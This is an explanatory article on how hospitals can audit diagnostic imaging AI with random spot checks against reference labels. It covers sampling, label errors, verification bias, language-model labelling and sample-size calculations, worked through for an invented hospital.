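# Random spot checks of diagnostic AI against reference labels

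## What is a random spot check of a diagnostic AI?

A diagnostic AI is software that reads medical images, such as X-rays, CT scans or microscope slides of tissue, and flags those in which it finds signs of disease. Hospitals can use a random spot check to estimate how often the software is wrong. Staff draw a random sample of cases the AI has already read, establish the right answer for each, called the reference label, and count the AI's errors. The reference label may come from pathology, an expert panel, the patient's later course or the radiologist's report.

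Radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by December 2025, according to Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found plans for monitoring after deployment for only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe in 2024. Ten were not yet monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were still in early validation. The group was small and hand-picked, but a larger one might well have shown even less monitoring, since the interviewers sought out people with an interest in AI.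 The method these radiologists described most often was to go back over old cases by hand and compare the AI's result with the radiologist's report, and a random spot check is a more disciplined version of this.

### One check, step by step

The calculations here use an invented hospital, so their results are not empirical findings. The hospital's AI reads 10,000 scans a month, and 1% of the patients have the disease in question (the prevalence). The AI flags 90% of the patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of those without it unflagged (its specificity).

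Staff first choose the period and the eligible cases, for instance all adult scans that the AI read in March. The period should not span a software update, or the check will average the results of two different versions. British hospitals should have the update dates, because regulations in force since October 2024 require them to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, including the current version and the year it was installed, as the Royal College of Radiologists explains in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). Scans that the AI failed to process never enter the sample, so staff have to count them separately.

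Next comes the draw. Staff number the eligible cases and let a random number generator choose among them. Nobody picks cases by eye.

The experts who supply the reference labels should work without seeing the AI's answer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) calls for this in audits of a related technology, AI systems that grade clinical text. It cites a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. A reviewer swayed by the AI will record some of its missed cases as correct negatives, so the check will overstate the software's accuracy. A British teleradiology company took a partial precaution in *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, which concerns an AI for detecting bleeding in the skull. Its auditors looked at the original scan before they saw the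 radiologist's report and the AI's image. This let them form a first impression independently, but a reviewer can still change their answer after seeing the AI's unless they have already written it down.

With labels in hand, staff sort each case into one of four boxes according to what the AI answered and what the label is. They compare the result with a limit that they set before the draw. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give the general form of such a limit. If m is the chosen measure and δ a margin fixed beforehand, the AI has degraded when

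m(now) < m(validation) − δ.

If the validated sensitivity is 90% and the margin is ten percentage points, the limit is 80%. A hospital can also express its limit as an acceptance number, the largest number of errors the AI can make in the sample and still pass. Setting the limit early matters because people who rely on the software will find it easy to argue, after seeing a disappointing result, that it was close enough.

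The last step is to act on the results. The Royal College lists enhanced monitoring, additional sampling and temporary suspension as possible responses, and tells departments to raise changes in performance with the vendor, who may need to recalibrate, retrain or upgrade the model. In an illustration, the rate at which the AI and the radiologists disagree about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, which could prompt a review of the affected cases. The College sets no general sample size, frequency or threshold, and leaves local governance meetings to decide all three in proportion to clinical risk and workload.

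### The two-by-two table

If the invented hospital had a reference label for every scan in a month, the four boxes would look like this:

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the case | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| AI did not flag the case | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The ten diseased patients in the second row are the missed cases (false negatives). The 495 healthy patients in the first row are the false positives. Four measures follow from the table:

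- Sensitivity is 90 / 100, or 90%.
- Specificity is 9,405 / 9,900, or 95%.
- The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is 90 / 585, or about 15%.
- The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have it, is 9,405 / 9,415, or about 99.9%.

The positive predictive value is low because healthy patients outnumber diseased ones by 99 to 1. Even with a 5% error rate among the healthy, there are far more false flags than correct ones, so a low value does not mean that the software is broken.

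The negative predictive value is misleading in the other direction. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, the AI would miss 50 patients a month instead of ten, but the negative predictive value would fall only from 99.9% to 99.5%. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. It is just under 95% in the example, while a program that never flagged anybody would score 99%. Abou Mrad and colleagues give a similar example with 100 clinical notes, in which a grader that agrees with clinicians on 90 of them can have a sensitivity of 90% or zero, depending on how many of the notes are unsafe. A spot check therefore has to report the count in each box, especially the missed cases.

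A real check fills in the same table from a sample. A random sample of 500 scans from this hospital would include five diseased patients on average. Most of the difficulty in planning a check comes from having so few diseased patients.

### Why the draw must be random

When every eligible case has the same chance of selection, the share of errors in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the whole month, and a statistician can calculate how much too high or too low it may be by chance. Cases that arrive by any other route reflect what their senders tend to submit, so their share of errors may not match the month's.

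Counting the errors that users report, for example with an on-screen button to agree or disagree with the AI, is an unreliable way to monitor it, though it is the most tempting of these routes. One radiologist told Chow and colleagues that this is not monitoring at all, since some people click and others do not, and "you often click the errors rather than the normals". The invented AI makes 505 errors a month. If radiologists report 40% of the false positives, which are visible on the screen, and two of the ten missed cases come to light, the hospital has 200 reports. If the next month is busy and staff report only 20% of the false positives, the total drops to 101, about half as many, even though the AI has not changed.

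Missed cases are the weak point here, because nobody has a reason to recheck a scan the AI did not flag. The problem would be worst if AI issued normal reports without a radiologist, which UK law does not currently allow. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) consider that arrangement in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* and conclude that adverse-event reports would probably not be enough, because people seldom file them for medical devices. They suggest having radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the AI labelled normal.

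Audits that look systematic can have the same gap. In the simpler of the Royal College's two protocols for collapsed lung, staff review every chest X-ray that the AI flagged. This measures the positive predictive value but not how many cases the AI missed. In the example, the missed cases are among 9,415 scans that no reviewer opens. The College's fuller protocol compares the AI's results with all the written reports and sends disagreements to an expert. That finds many missed cases, but a collapsed lung that both the AI and the radiologist overlooked is counted as a true negative. For this reason, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reviewing a random sample of the cases where the AI and the radiologist agree.

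Failures are harder to notice in convenience samples, which are drawn from whatever is easiest to reach. In the teleradiology audit, the auditors "randomly selected" cases from a shared worklist, but only from clients whose systems they could log in to. If the other clients used different scanners, the audit could not have detected any problems those scanners caused. The result may still have been close to the truth, but the sample cannot show whether it was.

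### Why performance changes after approval

A diagnostic AI that performs well in a test before purchase may perform differently after deployment if patients, equipment, practice or software change. Such a change is called drift. Lundström and Lindvall (2022), in *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers’ Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, distinguish changes inside the AI from changes around it.

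Changes inside the AI, such as a retrained version or a new threshold, are easier to handle because somebody usually plans them and knows the date, but they can still be large. The Royal College describes an update to software that measures lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. When a department ran the old and new versions on the same scans, they gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change follow-up decisions.

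Conditions around the AI may change without notice. At one breast-screening site, the AI's recall rate tripled after a scanner received new software. A pandemic can alter who comes in for a chest X-ray, and a new referral pathway can send patients at an earlier stage of disease. Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) add in *RAISE* that the disease itself can change in appearance over time.

Guan and colleagues sort such changes by what happens to the relation between the inputs X (here, the images) and the true answer Y:

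- In covariate shift the mix of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays put, as when a hospital uses a model trained on elderly patients for younger ones.
- In label shift the prevalence P(Y) changes, but diseased patients look the way diseased patients always did, so P(X | Y) is constant.
- In concept shift P(Y | X) changes. New clinical guidelines, for instance, may attach a different diagnosis to the same findings.

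The distinction affects how one reads a spot check. Suppose label shift doubles prevalence in the invented hospital to 2%. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the AI misses 20 patients a month instead of ten, and its positive predictive value rises from 15% to 27%. A department would conclude that the software had got worse if it tracked only missed cases, or that it had improved if it tracked only the predictive value. Under concept shift, the AI's answers can stay the same while the correct answers change.

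Declines can be abrupt or slow. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland, in which models that predicted deaths in hospital could remain effective for over a year after training, declining gradually. Those models used patient records, so image-reading software may decline at a different pace. People who work with the AI every day are less likely to notice a slow decline than an abrupt one.

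### Evaluation, audit and monitoring

In the terms of the Royal College's guidance, a random spot check is an audit, which is a structured, periodic review of the AI's outputs against a reference standard. The guidance distinguishes audits from evaluation and monitoring, though people often confuse the three. Evaluation takes place before or at deployment and confirms that the AI performs as expected. Monitoring is the continuous or routine observation of operational and safety indicators to detect change. Confusingly, the College also uses "post-deployment monitoring" for everything a hospital does after deployment.

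Other frameworks divide the stages slightly differently. Cardoso and colleagues put live safeguards, which catch individual failures as they occur, between evaluation and later surveillance. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) has four phases, one of which assesses whether the tool is worth having. The American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting. It covers both evaluation before deployment and ongoing monitoring, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry*.

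Monitoring is fast and often cheap, because many indicators need no reference labels. For example, the Royal College suggests tracking the share of scans that the AI flags to detect drift between full audits. This works well when false positives surge, but the share barely changes when the AI loses sensitivity to a rare disease. If sensitivity in the invented hospital fell from 90% to 60%, the AI would flag 555 scans a month instead of 585, and chance typically moves that total by 20 or more. The number of missed cases would quadruple, from 10 to 40. Somebody has to look at unflagged scans and establish the right answer to detect that increase.

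### Spot checks among other methods

Lundström and Lindvall reviewed the methods hospitals can use to assure the quality of AI in radiology and pathology, and sorted them into seven groups. They classified the methods by whether they operate during the diagnosis of a single patient or separately from it, and by whether they are meant only to identify problems or also to act on them.

| Method | What it involves | When | Purpose |
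|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised local performance evaluation | Test the AI on local cases with known answers | Separately | Identify |
| Input and output data shift detection | Look for statistical changes in the images or in the AI's results | Separately | Identify |
| Auxiliary human/AI triage | Detect cases unsuited to the AI and route them to a person | During diagnosis | Act |
| Interactive verification | Have the clinician check the AI's result while working on the case | During diagnosis | Act |
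| Manual spot check review | Have experts scrutinise the AI's analyses of selected cases | Separately | Identify |
| Clinical output analysis | Study final reports, and how often clinicians overrule the AI | Separately | Identify |
| Issue-targeted scrutiny | Trace the cause of a known problem and find a remedy | Separately | Act |

Their "manual spot check review" is looser than the random spot check. They derive it from peer review, in which doctors review one another's work, and the reviewers may be clinicians, technical staff or both. Cases may be selected at random, weighted towards types with a higher risk of error, or chosen ad hoc when staff report something suspicious. Their description doesn't require a reference label for each case. A random spot check against reference labels does, like the local evaluation in the first row of the table, and it repeats that evaluation on new cases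 for as long as the AI is in use.

A hospital should review risky cases and staff reports to learn how its AI fails, but it can't use them to estimate the AI's overall error rate. If reviewers pool the results from 50 suspicious scans and 200 random ones, the AI will look worse than it is, and the figure will change from month to month with the number of suspicious scans people send in. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise analysing high-risk samples separately, which only requires recording how each case was selected.

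## What counts as the right answer for a checked case?

The two-by-two table for the invented hospital requires knowing which 100 patients have the disease. In practice, staff have only reference labels, and some will be wrong. When the label is wrong and the AI is right, the check counts an error that the AI did not make. When both are wrong in the same way, the check counts the AI's wrong answer as correct.

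### Sources of reference labels

The Royal College of Radiologists prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome to the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging. The more accurate labels tend to take longer or cost more, as this rough comparison shows:

| Source | Accuracy | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology | Usually the highest, but only for patients who had tissue removed | Days to weeks after the procedure | Little if the patient needed the procedure anyway |
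| Clinical outcome or follow-up | High for diseases that eventually cause symptoms | Months to years | Staff time to trace patients and link records |
| Panel of experts | Good, within the limits of what the image shows | Days to weeks | Two or more specialist readings per case |
| Single expert | Lower, since nobody catches a slip | Days | One specialist reading per case |
| Routine report | Variable, since the radiologist may have been in a hurry | None | Almost none |

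Pathology can confirm the diagnosis in few of the cases in a random sample, because most patients never have tissue removed. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) points out that outcomes can also mislead, because an AI may change the outcomes it predicts, so that its performance appears to fall when it has not. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents a stroke, the alert will look like a false alarm in the records.

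Most spot checks will therefore depend on people looking at the images again. Researchers who test software for detecting bleeding in the skull do this with varying thoroughness. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) combined the routine report with one additional reading for 2,960 scans. In *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2023) had experts seek consensus over repeated rounds for 527 scans. For *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model*, two radiologists reviewed 435 scans along with each patient's clinical record, course and final diagnosis. A hospital with a fixed budget must likewise choose between more cases and better labels.

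Some cases will stay uncertain whatever the method. Staff need to set a rule for them before the draw, because dropping them removes the hardest scans and probably makes the AI look better. One simple option is to report the result twice, counting the uncertain cases first as correct and then as errors.

### Why negative cases are hardest to settle

A biopsy can confirm a cancer, but doctors have no good reason to take tissue from a patient whose scan looks normal, so the label for such a patient usually means only that nobody has found anything yet. Andersen and colleagues list ethical concerns, scarce resources and delay as the obstacles to getting true answers, and all three are worst for patients who seem healthy.

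Breast screening is the clearest example of a case where the right answer can take years to emerge. Suppose neither the AI nor the radiologists flag anything on a woman's mammogram, but fourteen months later she finds a lump that turns out to be cancer. Doctors call this an interval cancer because it surfaced between two screening rounds. The NHS invites women every three years, so a hospital that wanted complete labels for its March mammograms would have to wait three years. By then it may well be using a different version of the software.

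Labelling the cases sooner makes the AI look better than it is. If the invented hospital's 10,000 scans were mammograms, the AI would catch 90 cancers and miss ten. Suppose four of the missed cancers surface within a year and the other six later. The measured sensitivity would be 90 / 94, or 96%, after one year and would fall to the true 90% only once all ten had surfaced.

Waiting introduces a different error, because some interval cancers were absent or too small to see at the time of screening. A reviewer has to go back to the old mammogram and judge whether there was anything to find. A reviewer who knows where the tumour appeared will easily see a faint shadow in the same place, so it helps to mix these mammograms with those of women who stayed healthy and not tell the reviewer which are which.

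### What label errors do to the result

Suppose the invented hospital uses a reference with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and the reference's errors are independent of the AI's. The reference labels 95 of the 100 diseased patients as positive, but it also labels 198 of the 9,900 healthy patients (2%) as positive. Only 95 of the 293 patients it labels positive, about a third, have the disease.

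The AI flags 90% of the 95 diseased patients and 5% of the 198 healthy ones. On average the table comes out like this:

| | Reference positive | Reference negative |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the case | 95.4 (85.5 diseased) | 489.6 (4.5 diseased) |
| AI did not flag the case | 197.6 (9.5 diseased) | 9,217.4 (0.5 diseased) |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 |

The measured sensitivity is 95.4 / 293, or about 33%, although the true figure is 90%. Nearly all the apparent misses are healthy patients whom the AI was right not to flag. The measured specificity, 9,217.4 / 9,707, is still 95%.

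In general, if p is the prevalence, S and C are the AI's true sensitivity and specificity, and R and Q are those of the reference,

measured sensitivity = [p·R·S + (1 − p)(1 − Q)(1 − C)] / [p·R + (1 − p)(1 − Q)].

The drop in measured sensitivity comes almost entirely from the reference's imperfect specificity, Q. If the reference found every diseased patient but mislabelled 2% of healthy ones, measured sensitivity would rise only to 34%. If it kept its 95% sensitivity but mislabelled one healthy patient in a thousand, measured sensitivity would rise to 82%. A hospital checking for a rare disease should therefore worry most about false positives in the reference labels.

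Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the same effect in 10,000 cases, with a perfectly accurate AI and a prevalence of 10% or more. At 10% prevalence, labels with 90% specificity reduced the AI's measured sensitivity to about 53%. (Their abstract gives that figure for a specificity of 95%, but the arithmetic gives 69% there.) At 30% prevalence, the measured sensitivity stayed above 79% for all the label errors they tried. When 90% of the patients had the disease, wrongly negative labels lowered the measured specificity instead.

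A flawed reference can still reveal change if its flaws stay the same, but only imperfectly. The Royal College says staff may not need to settle the truth of every case to detect drift if they apply the same method consistently. In the example, if the AI's true sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the measured figure would fall from 33% to 23%, a drop only a third as large. The measured figure also depends on prevalence. If prevalence doubled to 2% and the AI stayed the same, its measured sensitivity would rise from 33% to 47%, and this could hide a real decline.

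### Reviewing the disagreements

The usual remedy is to send disagreements to an expert, as in the Royal College's fuller protocol for collapsed lung. In the example, disagreements occur in about 687 of the 10,000 scans, or about 34 in a random sample of 500, so the extra work is modest.

If the expert is always right, 188.1 of the 197.6 apparent missed cases are healthy patients and only 9.5 are real misses. Among the 489.6 apparent false positives, the expert finds 4.5 patients with disease whom the reference had labeled healthy. The measured sensitivity becomes 99.9 / 109.4, or 91%. This is slightly too high because nobody reviewed the agreements, which include 9.9 healthy patients whom both the AI and the reference labeled diseased.

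The result is this good only because the example assumes that the AI and the reference make independent errors, but a small or faint abnormality is hard for everybody to detect. Suppose the five diseased patients the reference overlooks are all among the ten the AI misses. Those five then count as true negatives, so the review finds only the other five missed cases, and the measured sensitivity is 95%.

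Some evidence suggests that AI and radiologists make overlapping errors. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared three bleed detectors with radiologists. According to AuntMinnie's *Study reinforces radiologist role in ICH diagnosis*, the AI and the radiologists together could in theory reach a sensitivity of 99.5%, but overlapping errors limit this in practice.

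*Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* gives an idea of how many errors could go unnoticed. The researchers ran a detector on 4,946 emergency head scans from 18 hospitals in 2020. The AI and the radiology reports both found a bleed in 205 scans and disagreed about 162. A neuroradiologist, blinded during the review, re-read the 162 and confirmed 62 bleeds. Only the radiologists had found 33 of these, and only the AI had found the other 29. The researchers concluded that the AI missed 12.4% of bleeds and the reports missed 10.9%.

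Both percentages are out of 267 bleeds, the 205 agreed ones plus the 62 confirmed ones. They leave out any bleeds among the 4,579 scans that the AI and the report both called negative. If the AI's errors and the report's were independent, there would be about five such bleeds (33 × 29 / 205), too few to matter much. If there were 20, the AI's miss rate would be 53 / 287, or 18%. The only way to find out is to review some of the agreed negatives, and how many to review is a question of sampling design.

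### Reviewers who know the AI's answer

Reviewers are not shown the AI's answers because people tend to defer to an AI. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement for five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) call this tendency automation bias and warn that fatigue may make it worse. Reviewers who work through hundreds of mostly normal scans are likely to be tired.

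In a spot check, this bias can turn a fail into a pass. Suppose the sample has 100 truly positive cases, and reviewers who see the AI's answers accept half of its missed cases as negative. If the true sensitivity is 90%, they record five of the ten missed cases and measure 90 / 95, or 95%. If the true sensitivity then falls to 70%, they record 15 of the 30 missed cases and measure 70 / 85, or 82%. A hospital that requires at least 80% would pass the AI, although its true sensitivity is ten points too low.

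To hide the AI's answer from reviewers, staff have to remove any outlines or arrows the software drew on the images, and they should mix flagged and unflagged scans in one list. A reviewer who knows that a batch contains only flagged cases knows the AI's answer to all of them. The original report can also reveal the answer if the radiologist had seen the AI's result.

This last problem affects any check that uses routine reports as the reference. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that its comparison is biased because the radiologists could see the AI's results when they dictated their reports. A hospital can avoid this bias for a limited period by running the AI in shadow mode, where the software reads the scans but clinicians do not see its results. The Royal College suggests shadow mode for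 the first phase of an audit. Once the AI is in normal use, independent labels require a fresh reading by someone who has seen neither the AI's answer nor the report.

### Patients who never get the definitive test

Patients whom the AI flags are more likely to have a biopsy or a further scan. If staff include only patients with a definitive result, flagged patients will be over-represented. This verification bias raises the measured sensitivity and lowers the measured specificity.

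In the invented hospital, suppose that 80% of flagged patients and 20% of unflagged patients have the definitive test:

| | Disease found | No disease found | Tested | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the case | 72 | 396 | 468 | 585 |
| AI did not flag the case | 2 | 1,881 | 1,883 | 9,415 |

If calculated from the tested patients alone, sensitivity would be 72 / 74, or 97%, and specificity would be 1,881 / 2,277, or 83%. The true sensitivity is 90% and the true specificity is 95%.

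Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It takes the share of diseased patients among those tested, separately for flagged and unflagged cases, and applies each share to all the patients in that group:

- Flagged: 72 / 468 × 585 = 90 diseased patients.
- Unflagged: 2 / 1,883 × 9,415 = 10 diseased patients.

The corrected sensitivity is 90 / (90 + 10), or 90%. There are 495 healthy patients among the flagged cases and 9,405 among the unflagged, so the corrected specificity is 9,405 / 9,900, or 95%.

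The correction assumes that, among patients with the same AI result, those who had the test are no more likely to have the disease than those who did not. But doctors usually test an unflagged patient because she has symptoms or because something else worries them. If the 1,883 tested patients included six of the ten missed cases instead of two, the correction would estimate 30 missed cases and put the sensitivity at 75%. Analysts can apply the correction separately to patients with and without symptoms, but they can't do the same for reasons nobody recorded.

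Even when the assumption holds, the corrected sensitivity depends on very few patients. It would be 95% if one diseased patient had happened to be among the tested negatives, and 82% if there had been four. A random spot check avoids the assumption because a random number generator, rather than a doctor, decides which patients get a reference label. This works only if staff obtain a label for every case in the sample, even when doing so is inconvenient.

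### Labels extracted by language models

Reading thousands of reports by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. The model labels each report according to whether the radiologist's text describes the disease. Earlier programs did this with keywords and grammar rules. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, an overview of the field, cites studies that found such rules had produced much less accurate labels for a well-known set of chest X-rays than first reported.

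Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4 Turbo as a way to monitor Aidoc, a commercial bleed detector, in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*. They collected 332,809 head CT examinations from 37 US radiology practices between December 2023 and May 2024. Aidoc had flagged 13,569 of them, about 4%. ChatGPT read the impression, the short conclusion of a radiology report, and the researchers refined its instructions on more than 1,000 reports, according to *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection*. Radiologists who could not see Aidoc's output then reviewed 200 randomly selected flagged cases.

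Carey reports in *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring* that ChatGPT correctly labelled 120 of the 200 cases as bleeds and 79 as negative. Its one error was labelling a bleed as negative, so its positive predictive value was 100% and its negative predictive value 98.8%. Aidoc did less well on these cases, with 71 false positives. The odds of a false positive were about seven times as high on scans from Philips machines as on scans from GE machines, and false positives were also more common on scans with image artefacts.

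The review also found seven bleeds that Aidoc had flagged and the radiologists had missed. ChatGPT had only one false negative, so its 79 "true negatives" must include these seven patients. It had classified their reports correctly, but the reports were wrong. A hospital that used ChatGPT's labels without a second review would have counted these seven correct findings as false positives.

The bigger limitation is that all 200 cases came from the flagged scans. Nobody reviewed any of the 319,240 scans that Aidoc had not flagged, so the study cannot show how many bleeds Aidoc missed. The Begg and Greenes correction cannot solve this, because no unflagged patient has a definitive label. The language model classified all 79 negative reports correctly, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of almost 4%. In the example above, an error rate of 2% was enough to reduce the measured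 sensitivity to 33%.

Flanders and colleagues got much weaker results from a harder test. They ran nine language models on the reports of 29,766 head CT examinations from 14 hospitals. Two radiologists then read 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where the bleed detector and the language models disagreed. In 236 of these (14%), the radiologists could not tell from the impression whether the patient had a bleed, for instance because it mentioned only that nothing had changed. On the rest, the best models reached an area under the curve of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A common mistake was to count swelling or blood on the scalp as bleeding inside the skull. As the researchers say, these figures understate how the models would do on ordinary reports, but the result of a spot check depends on the cases where the detector and the language models disagree.

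Flanders and colleagues also scored the same bleed detector against several sets of labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the detector scored 0.52 against labels from GPT-4o alone and 0.57 against labels chosen by a vote of nine models. A hospital that changed its labelling model between two spot checks could mistake such a difference for a change in the detector.

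Errors in the labels may also explain some disappointing results. In *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model*, Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o labels to judge a bleed detector on 48,208 examinations. They measured a sensitivity of 81.5%, well below the 93.6% in the product's FDA clearance. On 100 test reports, the labels had shown 96% sensitivity and 97% specificity, but 100 reports are too few to tell 97% from 99%. If the labels' specificity across the whole set was 99% and their errors were independent of the detector's, a detector with a true sensitivity of 93.6% would have scored about 80%, which would account for the whole gap. The mix of patients is another possible explanation, because the detector found only 66.8% of chronic bleeds, against 86.8% of acute ones. An earlier evaluation that also used language models, *Beyond FDA Clearance*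 (2024), measured 92.2% sensitivity for a bleed detector with the same clearance figures.

More recent work is encouraging for reports that follow a template. In *Who labels best?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models on 2,923 structured reports of CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.98, and eight radiologists who copied out the same information scored 0.92. F1 combines the share of labels found with the share of assigned labels that are right, and 1 is perfect. A combined method, in which simple rules handled most entries and a language model handled only those the rules could not, scored 0.99 and cut the time from 32.2 hours to one. The OpenAI models tested dated from April 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, especially on free text. But the study measured accuracy against the text of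 the reports, so even a better model would miss a clot that the radiologist did not mention.

They also spot-checked their own reference by drawing 400 entries at random from those that the rules had accepted without human review. They found no errors, which puts the error rate below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. A hospital can audit its labels in the same way, but for a rare disease that limit is not strict enough. If 0.75% of the healthy patients in the invented hospital were wrongly labeled positive and all other labels were correct, the AI's measured sensitivity would be 54%, so an expert would still have to review the cases where the AI and the labels disagree.

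## How does disease prevalence set the number of cases to check?

The number of cases a hospital needs to label depends mainly on how common the disease is, because sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the AI correctly identifies. Scans of healthy patients can reveal false positives, but they can't show whether the AI finds disease. If staff draw n cases at random and the prevalence is p, only about n × p of them can be used to measure sensitivity.

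At 1% prevalence, 80 random cases include 0.8 diseased patients on average. The chance that they include none is 0.99⁸⁰, or 45%, and then staff cannot calculate sensitivity. *Approaches to Sampling for Quality Control of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research* (Chetverikov, Arzamasov and colleagues, 2023) recommends 80 cases for periodic checks of the AI services in Moscow's health system. These checks are meant to find out whether more than 10% of the AI's results have technical defects, which are far more common than missed diseases. In the invented hospital, 80 cases would contain about four AI errors, nearly all of them false positives. Only about one in 13 such samples would include a missed case.

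Much larger collections have the same problem. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) compared AI results across several large sets of X-rays, and some of the rarest findings appeared in only 3 to 21 examinations. The researchers warn that chance dominates the estimates for such findings. They analysed findings with a prevalence below 1% separately.

### Buderer's formula

Nancy Buderer published the usual formula for the number of cases in 1996. Suppose a sample contains D diseased patients and the AI flags each of them with probability Se, its true sensitivity. The measured sensitivity will vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of

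√[Se(1 − Se) / D].

About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard deviations of the truth. Call this multiplier z, and let d be the largest error the hospital is willing to accept. Then d = z√[Se(1 − Se) / D], and solving for D gives

diseased patients needed: D = z² × Se(1 − Se) / d²

total cases needed: n = D / p.

To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138.3 diseased patients, which rounds up to 139. That number is the same for every disease. To find about that many, the hospital must check 278 random cases if half the patients have the disease, but 13,900 if 1% do.

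| Prevalence | Sensitivity of 90%, within 10 points | Sensitivity of 90%, within 5 points | Sensitivity of 90%, within 3 points | Specificity of 95%, within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 278 | 770 | 914 |
| 25% | 140 | 556 | 1,540 | 610 |
| 10% | 350 | 1,390 | 3,850 | 508 |
| 5% | 700 | 2,780 | 7,700 | 482 |
| 1% | 3,500 | 13,900 | 38,500 | 462 |
| 0.5% | 7,000 | 27,800 | 77,000 | 460 |

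The invented hospital would have to label every scan for six weeks to collect 13,900 cases. It could accept less certainty. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* (Malhotra and Indrayan, 2010) reports that moving from 95% to 90% confidence multiplies the sample by about 0.70, which still leaves 9,700 cases. Doubling the margin of error to ten points saves more, cutting the sample to a quarter, or 3,500 cases, but a measured sensitivity of 90% could then mean a true sensitivity anywhere from 80% to 100%.

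These totals are slightly too low, because 13,900 cases include 139 diseased patients only on average. About half the samples of that size will have fewer. To be 95% sure of getting at least 139, the hospital would have to draw about 16,000 cases.

Staff also have to guess the sensitivity before they measure it. If it has fallen to 70%, they need 323 diseased patients for a margin of five points, and with 139 the margin widens to almost eight. For a given number of diseased patients, the estimate becomes less precise as sensitivity falls to 50%.

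Studies of common conditions can need only a few hundred cases. *Training of Field-Workers for Rapid Assessment of Scabies Prevalence*, a study in Mozambique, used Buderer's method to calculate a minimum of 192 participants at an expected prevalence of 25%. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, which tested software that looks for 16 abnormalities on CT scans, assumed the same prevalence. It needed 59 diseased cases for a margin of error of ten percentage points, and dividing 59 by 0.25 gave 236 scans. At 1% prevalence, the same calculation would give 5,900 scans.

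The 25% prevalence in the CT study was an average over all the abnormalities, so the planned sample was too small for the rarer ones. An abnormality present in 5% of scans would appear in about 11 of the 229 finally analysed, and the margin of error for its sensitivity would be about 23 percentage points. A hospital whose AI detects several diseases should base its sample size on the rarest one it wants to measure.

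Many researchers skip the sample size calculation. Malhotra and Indrayan cite a review of 40 diagnostic accuracy studies published in leading eye journals in 2005. Only one study reported calculating its sample size beforehand.

### Why specificity and overall accuracy look reassuring

Measuring specificity takes few cases when a disease is rare, because almost every patient in the sample is healthy. The formula is the same, with specificity in place of sensitivity and 1 − p in place of p. The invented hospital can measure a specificity of 95% to within two points with 462 cases. Those cases would include four or five diseased patients, too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity.

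Overall accuracy takes just as few cases to measure, since every case counts towards it. But if the invented AI's sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, its accuracy would fall only from 94.95% to 94.55%. About 460 cases are enough to measure accuracy to within two points, which is five times the size of this change. To narrow the margin to 0.4 points, staff would have to label about 11,500 cases.

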